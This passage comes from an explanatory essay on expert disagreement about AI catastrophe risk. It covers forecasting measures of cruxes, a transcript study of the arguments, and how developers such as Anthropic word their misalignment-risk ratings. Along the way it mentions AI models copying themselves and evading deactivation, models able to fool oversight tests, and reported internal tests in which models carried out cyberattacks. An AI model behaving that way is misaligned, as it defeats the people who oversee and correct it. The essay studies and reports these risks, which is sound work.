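| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so the group did not clearly move in either direction. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of those six said they did so because of how governments and the public were reacting to AI risk. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and regulators were starting to respond. A fourth cited how often other species had died out after humans arose. Most of the small convergence therefore seems to have come from the news rather than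 the sceptics' arguments.

The researchers considered four explanations for the disagreement. The groups might have misunderstood each other, expected different things to happen by 2030, expected different things to happen later, or had different outlooks on the world in general.

Moderate evidence suggests that the dispute was not a simple misunderstanding. After the project, the institute asked participants for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups gave similar lists. Both said the sceptics relied on the difficulty of killing everyone, the number of things that would have to go wrong, and the lack of real examples. They also agreed that the concerned participants relied on the speed of progress, the difficulty of making AI systems safe, and developers' incentives to be careless.

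However, a participant can list an opponent's arguments without understanding why anyone finds them convincing, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. Seven sceptics were satisfied with the concerned group and one was dissatisfied. Six concerned participants were satisfied with the sceptics and three were dissatisfied.

### Measuring how much a question matters

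In ordinary use, a crux can be a very unlikely event. The sceptics would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, but they gave this only a 0.25% chance. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events "red flags". For their main results, they wanted questions whose answers would change people's minds on average, so they weighted each change by its probability.

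They call this average the value of information. Let p be your present credence in a catastrophe, c the chance you give to a yes, and p₁ and p₀ your credences after a yes and after a no. The size of a change from p to a new credence q is

K(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

using logarithms to base 10. The value of information is the expected size of the change:

VOI = c × K(p₁, p) + (1 − c) × K(p₀, p).

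In the report's example, Alice has a 20% credence in catastrophe. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her credence would rise to 28% if that happened and fall to 15.7% if it didn't. The value of information is then

0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027 = 0.0045.

That number is meaningful mainly in comparison with the score of the best possible question, whose answer would tell Alice for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. For someone who gives the catastrophe a 20% chance, that question would score 0.217, so Alice's question has about 2% of the maximum value.

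The researchers used logarithms because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. The raw score still gives the second change about nine times as much weight, but if you divide each score by that person's maximum, the first change counts for about six times as much as the second. Comparing the two groups by raw score alone would therefore make nearly every question look unimportant to the sceptics.

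Most participants found at least one question in the set fairly informative. The question most informative to each participant had 5.3% of the maximum value for the median concerned participant and 9.5% for the median sceptic. The report illustrates these figures with two invented people, each considering a question with a 20% chance of a yes. The concerned person's risk estimate would go from 25% to 6.2% after a yes or 29.7% after a no. The sceptic's would go from 1% to 3.37% after a yes or 0.41% after a no.

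Both sets of figures average out to the person's present credence:

concerned: 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%;

sceptic: 0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% = 1%.

They have to. If you expected tomorrow's evidence to lower your credence on average, you would already have reason to lower it today.

### Why a shared question may leave the gap unchanged

Suppose the two invented people are considering the same question. They are 24 percentage points apart now. After a yes they would be 2.83 points apart, because the concerned person would have come down and the sceptic gone up. After a no they would be 29.29 points apart. The expected gap is

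0.2 × 2.83 + 0.8 × 29.29 = 24 points,

exactly what it is today, although the question is informative for both of them.

When two people give a question the same chance of a yes, they should also expect the gap between their credences to stay the same on average, because neither expects their own credence to change on average. The exception is when one answer would make the concerned person the less worried of the two. The expected gap is then larger than today's.

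Two people can expect the answer to a question to narrow the gap between their forecasts, in percentage points, only if they disagree about how likely each answer is. In an ideal case from the report, one person puts the risk of extinction at 1% and another puts it at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% if it didn't. But the first person gives such growth a 1% chance, and the second gives it a 44% chance. They disagree only about how likely the growth is, so they will almost agree once they know whether it happened.

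The value of discrimination measures how close a question comes to this ideal. If two people have credences a and b, their disagreement is

D(a, b) = (a − b) × log(odds of a / odds of b).

This is what each would gain by adopting the other's credence if the other was right, added together, when a logarithmic rule scores their forecasts. The value of discrimination is the present disagreement minus the expected disagreement once the answer is known:

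VOD = D(now) − [c × D(after a yes) + (1 − c) × D(after a no)].

A question with a positive value is a "convergent" crux, and one with a negative value is "divergent". The two people may give different chances of a yes, so the researchers combine these into a single c by taking the geometric mean of the two odds.

This measure can rise even when the gap in percentage points doesn't. The two invented people stay 24 points apart on average, but the measure rises by 30%, mainly because an answer of "no" would make the concerned person's odds about 100 times the sceptic's, instead of 33 times.

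### The best convergent crux

The best convergent crux was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar project would conclude by 31 December 2030 that leading models can acquire resources, devise effective ways to copy themselves, and evade deactivation outside a controlled environment.

The institute compared every sceptic with every concerned participant, making 121 pairs. The METR question, asked in a short and a long version, was the best convergent crux for 49 pairs. No other question was the best for more than seven. For the median pair, the METR question removed about 5% of the disagreement. The report gives that pair's forecasts under the aliases Blake and Yael.

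| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present credence in catastrophe | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Credence after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Credence after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The geometric mean of their odds gives a 22.2% chance that the answer is yes. At that probability, the value of discrimination is 5.35% of their present disagreement. The expected gap is 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 percentage points, one point less than today's 22.7. Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48, apparently because they took 5.35% off 22.7, but that percentage applies to disagreement measured on the logarithmic scale. The reduction is close to 5% either way.

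The gap narrows because Blake and Yael disagree about how likely a yes is. The expected gap stays at 22.7 points under Yael's forecast of 31.5%, but falls to 20.9 under Blake's 15%. The 5% reflects a compromise between these two forecasts. Blake's credence would hardly change whatever METR found, so nearly all of the expected narrowing comes from changes in Yael's. Blake expects the evidence to reassure Yael, but Yael doesn't expect to be reassured on average.

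The groups' medians show the same pattern. The concerned group put the chance of a yes answer at 25% and would lower its estimate to 22.8% after a no. The sceptics' tenfold increase after a yes matters less because they thought that answer was so unlikely.

Participants also disagreed about what a yes would mean. Some concerned participants thought it would be good news that evaluators had caught such abilities in time. One sceptic objected that the models might have the three abilities only in a very weak form, and that discovering them would make people build better safeguards. The third ability, evading deactivation, is particularly vague. It might require only starting new copies with several cloud companies, or it might require breaking into secure private data centres, which is much harder. One concerned participant said the forecast depended heavily on what would count.

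By late 2026, neither METR nor any similar project appears to have reached this conclusion about a model. The question stays open until the end of 2030, so the concerned participants cannot yet treat the answer as no. Those who thought a yes was substantially likely can find each year without one slightly reassuring, provided that evaluators are still looking for these abilities and would publish their findings.

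### Questions that matter to only one side

The questions that mattered most to one group usually mattered little to the other. This table gives each group's median forecasts for five of these questions. The medians in a row can come from different people, so they don't always average to the group's current credence.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Risk after a yes | Risk after a no | Sceptics: chance | Risk after a yes | Risk after a no |
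|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 32% | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Superforecasters' median for extinction reaches 5% | 30% | 28% | 17% | 5% | 1.00% | 0.02% |
| Two major powers declare war and fight for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 19% | 2% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 24% | 5% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
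| METR finds the three dangerous abilities | 25% | 25% | 23% | 1% | 1.00% | 0.10% |

Alignment here means making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. A solution would almost remove the concerned group's fear but would not change the median sceptic's view. Both groups gave a solution a 5% chance, so they disagree only about what it would mean. The concerned group was to choose the experts who would judge whether alignment had been solved, which may be one reason the sceptics would ignore the result.

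For both groups, the most informative question about 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because a peer's change of mind carries information, not because of loyalty. If a researcher you trust halves her estimate, she has probably learned something, and you can update on that before you know what it was. But such questions are poor double cruxes because the two sides trust different people. The concerned group gave some weight to superforecasters, but the median sceptic gave none to alignment researchers.

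The question about alignment researchers was also the most divergent. In the median pair, Riley put the risk at 30% and Claire at 0.0000001%. Riley gave a 20% chance that the researchers would halve their estimates, and would lower her own to 15% if they did and raise it to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire gave the event a 1% chance and would not change her estimate either way. Combining their two probabilities gives about 5%, which makes the expected gap grow from 30 percentage points to about 33. Using Riley's 20% instead would leave it at 30. As with Blake and Yael, the sceptic thought a negative answer was more likely than the concerned person did. That answer would raise Riley's estimate but lower Yael's, so this question widens the expected gap, while the one for Blake and Yael narrows it.

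Six questions, several of them on popular topics of debate, had no value for the median person in either group. They included whether the US economy would grow by an average of at least 4% a year, whether the government would require tests before AI models are released, and whether AI would write several scientific reviews and top-ten phone apps on its own. The wording may partly explain this. Many participants did not find 4% growth surprising, since the United States had grown that fast in the late 1990s. Two of the six questions were about whether AI systems with very different goals would all seek power, even though both groups considered that issue important.

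The participants answered about one question at a time, so nobody knows how far their views would move if several surprising things happened together. Two or three moderately good cruxes could matter more in combination than the 5% for the best one suggests, but if they provide the same information, combining them would add little.

### Disagreement about the years after 2030

Questions about 2030 explained little of the disagreement, so the researchers also asked about the longer term. Both groups thought powerful AI would probably arrive by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important mental work by then, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the groups expected very different consequences. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the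 sceptics' was 2450. Three of the eleven sceptics answered "never".

The sceptics gave several reasons for the delay. A few important tasks might still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. AI would need much better robots to gain control of physical resources. Society might also build powerful AI and then choose not to use it widely. The sceptics gave this a 20% chance, and the concerned group gave it 4%.

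The survey also asked when the wider harms from AI, such as a halving of the population, would first occur.

| When one of these harms first occurs | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not before 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The last row gives the 40% and 30% totals for the next thousand years, and the first row helps to show why they are so close. For an existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's final median was about 170 times the sceptics'. For the wider harms over the same period, it was less than five times as high. Extending the period to a thousand years lowers the ratio to 1.3. So most of the reduction came from broadening the outcome, although the longer period was needed to bring the groups close together.

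The sceptics' remaining doubts were about whether AI would kill most people, as well as whether a few would survive. They gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, while the concerned group gave 32%.

The longer-term questions also revealed disagreement within each group. One was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The concerned group's median probability was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, and every sceptic gave a lower figure than every concerned participant. But when asked what such growth would mean, ten of the 22 participants said it would raise the risk, eight said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference. Some saw such growth as a sign that AI had become dangerously powerful, and others as a sign that people had learned to control it, so they would still disagree about the risk if it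 happened.

That leaves the groups' general outlooks, such as the sceptics' expectation that the world will change slowly and their distrust of long theoretical arguments. No single event by 2030 would show whether that outlook is right. It may also explain the different long-term expectations, because someone who expects slow change will expect AI to take longer to displace humans.

### Root disagreements in public debate

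Most disputes lack moderators and eight weeks of forecasts, but many can be studied from transcripts. *Why They Disagree*, which Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong revised in September 2026, looked for the sources of disagreement in almost all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. Language models read the transcripts. At each stage, one model from DeepSeek and one from Anthropic worked separately, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compared their answers and made the final decision.

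The models summarised what each guest had said about AI risk and extracted the conclusions and the premises behind them. They sorted the premises into five types. Most of these examples come from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, an optimist, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist. The last is from the investor Marc Andreessen.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Factual | Formal checks of software can never give complete certainty |
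| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually |
| Causal | Personal AI assistants will filter out manipulation by other AI systems |
| Definitional | Permanent control of AI is like a perpetual motion machine |
| Evaluative | Extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof |

The models then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, which produced 9,182 pairs. They classified the conclusions as incompatible in 7,526 pairs and found at least one specific clash between the premises in 7,477. A clash counted as a "root" if it did not depend on another clash.

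LeCun and Yampolskiy disagreed on seven questions, three of which did not depend on the others. These were whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones, and whether the historical pattern of inventing countermeasures applies to a disaster that allows no second chance. The other four, including whether improving AI also makes it safer, depended on the question of gradual improvement.

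Across all 7,477 pairs, people argued less about present facts than you would expect from how often they mentioned them.

| Type | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | 5.5% | 4.1% |

The types of disagreement varied by topic. On jobs, nearly half of the root disagreements were about forecasts. On AI companions, about a third of all clashes were about values, with speakers disagreeing about whether a relationship with a machine is good or even genuine. The researchers recommend a different remedy for each type. Evidence can eventually settle a disagreement about a forecast, experiments can test a causal claim, and a conflict of values may need negotiation.

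The number of pairs makes these percentages look more precise than they are. They come from only 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions, each of which appears in dozens of pairs. The researchers allowed for this and still found between 6 and 17 percentage points more causal disagreement than expected. But the podcast's host chose the guests, and a different host might have invited people who argue more about values.

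The models' interpretation of the arguments is another source of error. About three-quarters of the conclusions in the study relied on at least one premise that the speaker had left unstated, so the models had to supply it. They supplied more than 40% of the evaluative premises, so the low share of moral disagreement depends partly on how accurately they did so. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they checked them against summaries that the models had written. The students also did not check the later step, in which the models sorted the disagreements by type. The types can be hard to distinguish. In the LeCun and Yampolskiy comparison, the models labelled one root causal and another factual, although Yampolskiy's side of both was the same claim about second chances.

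The five types also don't include a separate category for disagreements about what counts as good evidence, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. Andreessen, for example, dismissed arguments about existential risk as untestable speculation. The 2023 project found that standards of evidence were one of the main differences between its two groups. A reader who relied only on the table could conclude that better causal research would settle the matter, even though the two sides might not agree on which research to believe.

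### Whether understanding brings agreement

If people disagreed about AI because they had not heard each other's arguments, clarifying them would bring people together. Some survey evidence seems to support this. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of beliefs. In one, AI is a tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves, and the risks are overstated. In the other, AI is more like an agent that will develop its own drive to survive.

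The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the thesis about power-seeking that Thorstad disputes. The claim that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI was close to a crux. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers rated it 1.3 on average and academics 2.9.

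Field concludes that better communication should start with these basic concepts. The survey can't show that this would change anyone's mind, because people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about AI safety. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and only about ten of those were safety researchers. The clusters also overlapped. While 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

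The 2023 project is a better test of whether explanation helps. The sceptics read the other side's case, questioned its specialists and could summarise its arguments, yet their median forecast moved by only 0.02 percentage points. They were mostly superforecasters, so AI engineers might respond differently, but unfamiliarity with the arguments can't be the whole reason for the dispute.

People who already know the arguments have reason to change their views when they learn the answer to a crux, not when they merely find one. Most of the project's questions resolve in 2030, so unchanged views do not yet show that the effort failed. A better objection is that even the answer to the best question will probably leave about 95% of the disagreement in place.

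The results are more useful to people outside the dispute. A government official who had assumed that sceptics doubt the arrival of powerful AI would learn that they expect it about as confidently as the concerned group does. She could stop paying for studies of that question and instead fund evaluations of whether models can copy themselves, which nearly all the participants would take into account. *Why They Disagree* also aims to help observers understand a debate, whether or not the speakers ever agree.

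People who disagree about what will happen can still agree on what to do. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario for the arrival of superhuman AI. The same month, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI's effects will be gradual, like those of earlier inventions. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say that a middle ground between the two views is hard to find, and that people committed to one worldview struggle to understand another.

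That November, people from both sides nevertheless wrote a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). They agree that alignment is unsolved and that AI should not control critical systems on its own, and they support transparency from developers, independent audits, and governments that can keep track of what AI companies are doing. They still disagree about the speed of change. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate rapidly around the time that AI automates AI research, so a plausible crux is whether that acceleration will happen. Governments could adopt the measures both sides support before this question is settled, and audits of AI companies might help them answer it.

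## Reporting uncertainty and dissent to readers

An auditor who has examined an AI company has to report to officials who have not seen the evidence. The report may be hundreds of pages long, but the officials may remember only a phrase from it, such as "the risk is low". Two officials can read that phrase and form very different beliefs about the risk.

### What analysts meant by "serious possibility"

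In March 1951 American intelligence agencies warned their government that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials behind the estimate, what odds he had in mind. Kent said 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The planner was startled because he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then put the same question to his colleagues on the board that had worked on the text. They had agreed on the wording, but their answers ranged from a 20% chance to an 80% chance, as Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

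Kent had asked only a handful of people. Wark surveyed more widely in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* and found that analysts broadly agreed on the meaning of "probable" and a few equivalents but disagreed a great deal about other phrases.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix the problem with a table of odds. They first assigned odds to eleven phrases, but the evidence behind most estimates couldn't support such fine distinctions, so they cut the list to five. They reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned adjectives in front of it. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" in August 2026 follows Kent's rule for "possible".

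The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has a similar scale. This table lists its main terms beside Kent's.

| Kent's phrase | Chance | IPCC term | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| | | Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Almost certain | 87–99% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Probable | 63–87% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Chances about even | 40–60% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
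| Probably not | 20–40% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Almost certainly not | 2–12% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| | | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The IPCC's ranges overlap, so both groups in the 2023 study could call an AI catastrophe "unlikely", although the sceptics gave it a 0.12% chance and the concerned participants 20%. "Exceptionally unlikely" likewise covers both the median sceptic's 0.12% and the lowest sceptic's 0.0001%, although the first is 1,200 times the second. Both scales work best for everyday probabilities and have few terms for the small ones that matter in discussing disasters.

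The IPCC also uses a scale for confidence. Under its 2010 guidance note, by Michael Mastrandrea and colleagues, authors grade the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust and the agreement about it as low, medium or high, then combine the two grades into a level of confidence from "very low" to "very high". They normally use the likelihood terms only for findings in which they have high confidence. The evidence about an AI catastrophe is limited and agreement is low, so an author who followed these rules would probably report low confidence and give no likelihood. The guidance reserves low-confidence findings for areas of major concern and asks authors to explain why they include them.

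### Whether readers use the definitions

Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought his table gave language a false precision. He admitted that they had one good argument, which was that many readers are poets too and will ignore whatever definition the writer had in mind.

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por showed volunteers sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probability each one conveyed. The volunteers read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, placing "very likely" too low and "very unlikely" too high, even when they could consult the IPCC's table of definitions. Their interpretations also varied with their political ideology and their existing views on climate change.

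Other volunteers saw the numbers inside the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", and their answers were closer to the intended meaning. Budescu and colleagues repeated the comparison in 24 countries and 17 languages and found the same pattern in all of them (*The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World*, 2014). Many answers still fell outside the official range, but printing the number worked better than a glossary and adds only a few characters.

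Writers may resist stating probabilities as numbers because they are more comfortable using words. In *Verbal versus Numerical Probabilities* (1990), Ido Erev and Brent Cohen found that most people preferred to give their own forecasts in words and to receive other people's in numbers.

### Anthropic's "very low" and "low"

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses labels of this kind for misalignment risk. By this it means the risk that a model with access to an organisation's systems will tamper with those systems or the organisation's decisions in a way that makes serious harm more likely later. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk from the company's models "very low, but not fully negligible". According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic meant that the models posed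 no "significant risk" of acting on their own in ways that "contribute significantly" to a later catastrophe, but "significant" is also vague.

During the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept describing the risk from its models as very low while reporting that it had grown. It rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, rated the risk very low but higher than for earlier models. Anthropic used nearly the same words in May in the system card for Opus 4.8, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*. (A system card is a developer's published account of a model's abilities and risks.) In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 again rated the risk very low but higher than for previous Sonnet models.

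In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its most capable models, raised the company's risk rating to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. Three of Anthropic's models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

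A reader can infer that Anthropic was more worried in August than in February, but not how much more. If "very low" means anything under 1%, the risk could have risen from 0.01% to 0.9%, a ninetyfold increase, without a new label, while a rise from 0.9% to 1.1% would have required one. The labels also don't distinguish a growing danger from a growing awareness of it. If the incidents revealed something that had been true of the models all along, February's rating was too low.

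Readers also have to check which risk the label describes. Anthropic (2026) concluded that catastrophic risks from releasing Opus 4.8 "remain low", an assessment that included chemical and biological weapons and automated AI research. The same card rated misalignment risk alone "very low". A journalist who compared May's "low" with August's could report that nothing had changed.

The August report gives critics more to work with than a label. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains its structure. Anthropic defines the risk as the expected catastrophic harm that misalignment would cause and nobody would prevent, so a "low" rating describes expected harm, not only probability. The company divides misalignment into kinds it has already seen, unknown kinds that would affect a model's behaviour almost everywhere, and unknown kinds that would appear only in particular situations.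 For each kind, it multiplies three terms, which are roughly the chance that the misalignment exists, the chance that it leads to catastrophic harm, and the chance that the company fails to prevent that harm.

Anthropic grades most of these terms in words. It considers unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", thinks it "somewhat likely" that the company would prevent the resulting catastrophe, and apparently does not grade the term in between. Suppose a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 10%, the top of the IPCC's range, puts the chance of failing to prevent the catastrophe at 40%, and sets the missing term to 100%. The product is 4%. If the reader instead takes "very unlikely" to mean 0.1%, which the text also allows, the product is 0.04%.

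Much of the argument also depends on Anthropic's claim that its models are "unlikely" to be good at evading oversight. The company often reasons that it would have noticed a given kind of misalignment, and that a model able to hide its behaviour would invalidate several of these arguments at once. If "unlikely" means about 20%, there is a one-in-five chance that the overall rating rests on tests the models could have fooled.

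A wide range, such as "between 0.01% and 2%", would let readers see which 250-fold disagreements Anthropic considers settled and which it doesn't. It would also claim little, which weakens the argument for using words instead, that a number would suggest knowledge Anthropic does not have. Kent's eleven phrases failed because of that objection to numbers.

### Grading the knowledge behind a number

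Early in 2026 Anthropic also gave a "very low" rating to the risk that Opus 4.6 or weaker models would automate research and development. Most of the company's tests had become too easy for the model to be informative. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. A reader who saw only the label could not have distinguished this rating from one based on years of measurements.

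Strength of knowledge is a grade for the evidence and assumptions behind a probability. Roger Flage and Terje Aven proposed a simple version in *Expressing and Communicating Uncertainty in Relation to Quantitative Risk Analysis* (2009). Knowledge is strong if the assumptions are very reasonable, there is plenty of reliable data, experts broadly agree, and analysts understand the process well enough to model it accurately. It is weak if at least one of these conditions is clearly not met, for instance if the assumptions are strong simplifications or the experts disagree. Anything in between is moderate.

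Astronomers can meet all four conditions for extinction from an asteroid, but nobody can meet any of them with much confidence for extinction from AI. If both risks were 0.1%, an official would have a strong reason to pay for a better estimate of the AI risk but little reason to pay for one of the asteroid risk.

When a decision can wait, a grade for the quality of the evidence is useful beside a probability because the grade shows how far the probability might move if you looked harder. The superforecaster who averaged two models of AI and the colleague who trusted a single one should therefore put different grades beside the same 0.39%. Someone who shares Kaplan and Garrick's view could object that the grade adds nothing because a probability already takes the quality of the evidence into account, but this is correct only for a bet that has to be placed today.

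Wilson and colleagues stress that the grade describes the knowledge, not the analyst's work. A careful assessment of a question with little data rests on weak knowledge, but it may still be much better than a careless assessment with plenty of data. They also looked at how researchers evaluate the fairness of AI hiring tools. Only one of 21 common measures could express uncertainty as a probability, and three-quarters of the results had no estimate of how much they might vary.

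A grade can be as vague as a label, and companies can be generous when they grade themselves. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the card is in places more reassuring than its evidence supports, although this does not show that the model is unsafe. Changes in a grade can be more informative than the grade itself. SiliconANGLE reported that in August Anthropic still judged that AI had not doubled the pace of progress, which is the company's threshold for concern about self-improving AI, but was less confident in this than before.

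The NUSAP scheme asks for more detail. Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz presented it in *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy* (1990), and the letters stand for the five things an analyst should report about a quantity:

- **Numeral:** the figure itself.
- **Unit:** what the figure measures.
- **Spread:** how much it could vary.
- **Assessment:** a judgment of how reliable it is.
- **Pedigree:** where it came from and how well it was produced.

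Analysts usually score pedigree from 0 to 4 on several criteria, such as how much direct data there is and how closely what was measured resembles what they want to know. In the dispute over laboratory-made flu, for example, Lipsitch and Inglesby's 0.2% infection rate came from real accidents, so it might score 3 for data. But those accidents happened in ordinary high-containment laboratories, so it might score only 2 for resemblance. Fouchier's much lower rate described his own laboratory and might score 4 for resemblance but 1 for data. Grading both estimates "moderate" would hide that the first is weaker on resemblance and the second on data. The scores are also judgments, and Fouchier would probably have scored his own data higher.

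### Pooling 0.12% and 20%

An official who receives two estimates of the same risk may want one. The simplest way to pool the 2023 study's two medians is to average them:

(0.12% + 20%) / 2 ≈ 10%.

Another way is to take the geometric mean of the odds, as Bates did for his headline figure. The sceptics' odds are about 1 to 832 and the concerned group's are 1 to 4. The square root of 832 × 4 is about 58, so the pooled odds are 1 to 58, or about 1.7%.

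The average is defensible if you think that one group is right and have no idea which. It is then your own credence in a catastrophe, and so the figure to use for maximising expected value. The geometric mean makes more sense if you think both groups are making noisy guesses at the same quantity, with errors that multiply or divide it. If forecasters are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, a simple average will tend to be too high, because the high errors add more than the low ones subtract. *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (Satopää et al., 2014) found that averaging log-odds and then making the result more extreme worked well for geopolitical forecasts. Those questions had answers within months, though, and nobody has such a test for forecasts about 2100.

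The two methods also respond differently to new evidence. If both groups see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10, the sceptics move to 1.2% and the concerned group to 71%.

| Method | Pool first, then update | Update first, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 53% | 36% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 15% | 15% |

The geometric mean is the same whether you pool before or after updating on the new evidence. The average gives 36% in the second case only because it still weights the groups equally. The concerned group had considered the new evidence much more probable than the other group had, so the evidence should also raise the weight you give the concerned group, from 50% to about 73%. With that change, the average is 53% either way.

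The geometric mean is very sensitive to low estimates. If the sceptics had said 0.0001%, the lowest estimate any of them gave, the geometric mean would fall from 1.7% to 0.05%, while the average would stay at 10%. If a single forecaster says zero, the geometric mean falls to zero.

Neither method can correct for who took part. The organisers recruited eleven people on each side. If they had recruited twenty sceptics and two concerned participants, with the same typical forecasts, the average over all 22 would have been 1.9% instead of 10%. The pooled figure would mainly have reflected whom the organisers invited. It would also have hidden that the two groups have different reasons and would respond to different evidence.

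For these reasons the two camps are usually better reported separately, each with its median and its range. The official may complain that she still has to make one decision. But she can often make it without a pooled number. Under the cost-loss rule, the two estimates lead to different choices only if a precaution costs between 0.12% and 20% of the loss it would prevent. Suppose it costs 5%. If *w* is the weight she gives to the concerned group, she should take it when

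*w* × 20% + (1 − *w*) × 0.12% > 5%,

which means when *w* is above about 25%. She now has to ask whether the concerned group has at least a one-in-four chance of being right, an easier question than whether the true risk is 1.7% or 10%. If a report has to print a single figure, it should name the pooling method and give the result of the other one beside it.

### Dissent in words

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped to write, describes disagreement among experts without combining their views into a single estimate. It treats three paths for AI progress up to 2030 as plausible: a slowdown, continued progress at the present rate, and a dramatic acceleration. It describes a wide spread of expert opinion on whether people could lose control of AI, instead of giving a probability. The 2025 edition was more specific, reporting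 that some experts considered loss of control implausible, others considered it likely, and others thought it moderately likely and worth attention because it would be so severe.

This keeps any camp from disappearing into an average and shows readers why the experts disagree. But "some" could mean five of the hundred experts or sixty. Wark's list of ambiguous expressions included quantity words, such as "few" and "several", as well as probability words. The authors could have asked every contributor for a private estimate and printed the distribution. They might reply that governments and institutions nominated many of the advisers, so the distribution would again depend on who was invited. Readers would still learn more from a count than from "some", if it came with a note on how the organisers chose the experts.

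Readers also need to know the terms under which a dissenter worked. On 20 October, METR published an outside assessment of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that they relied only on the company's internal version of the report, and that Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's review. This disclosure gives readers some reason to trust that the assessment reflects METR's own views, but it also shows that the reviewers could not check the report against the evidence behind it.

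### How audiences respond

Officials and companies sometimes fear that the public will stop trusting them if they admit uncertainty. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers*. In five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, readers saw figures on subjects such as unemployment, migration and global warming, either alone, with a numerical range, or with a statement in words that they were uncertain. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words.

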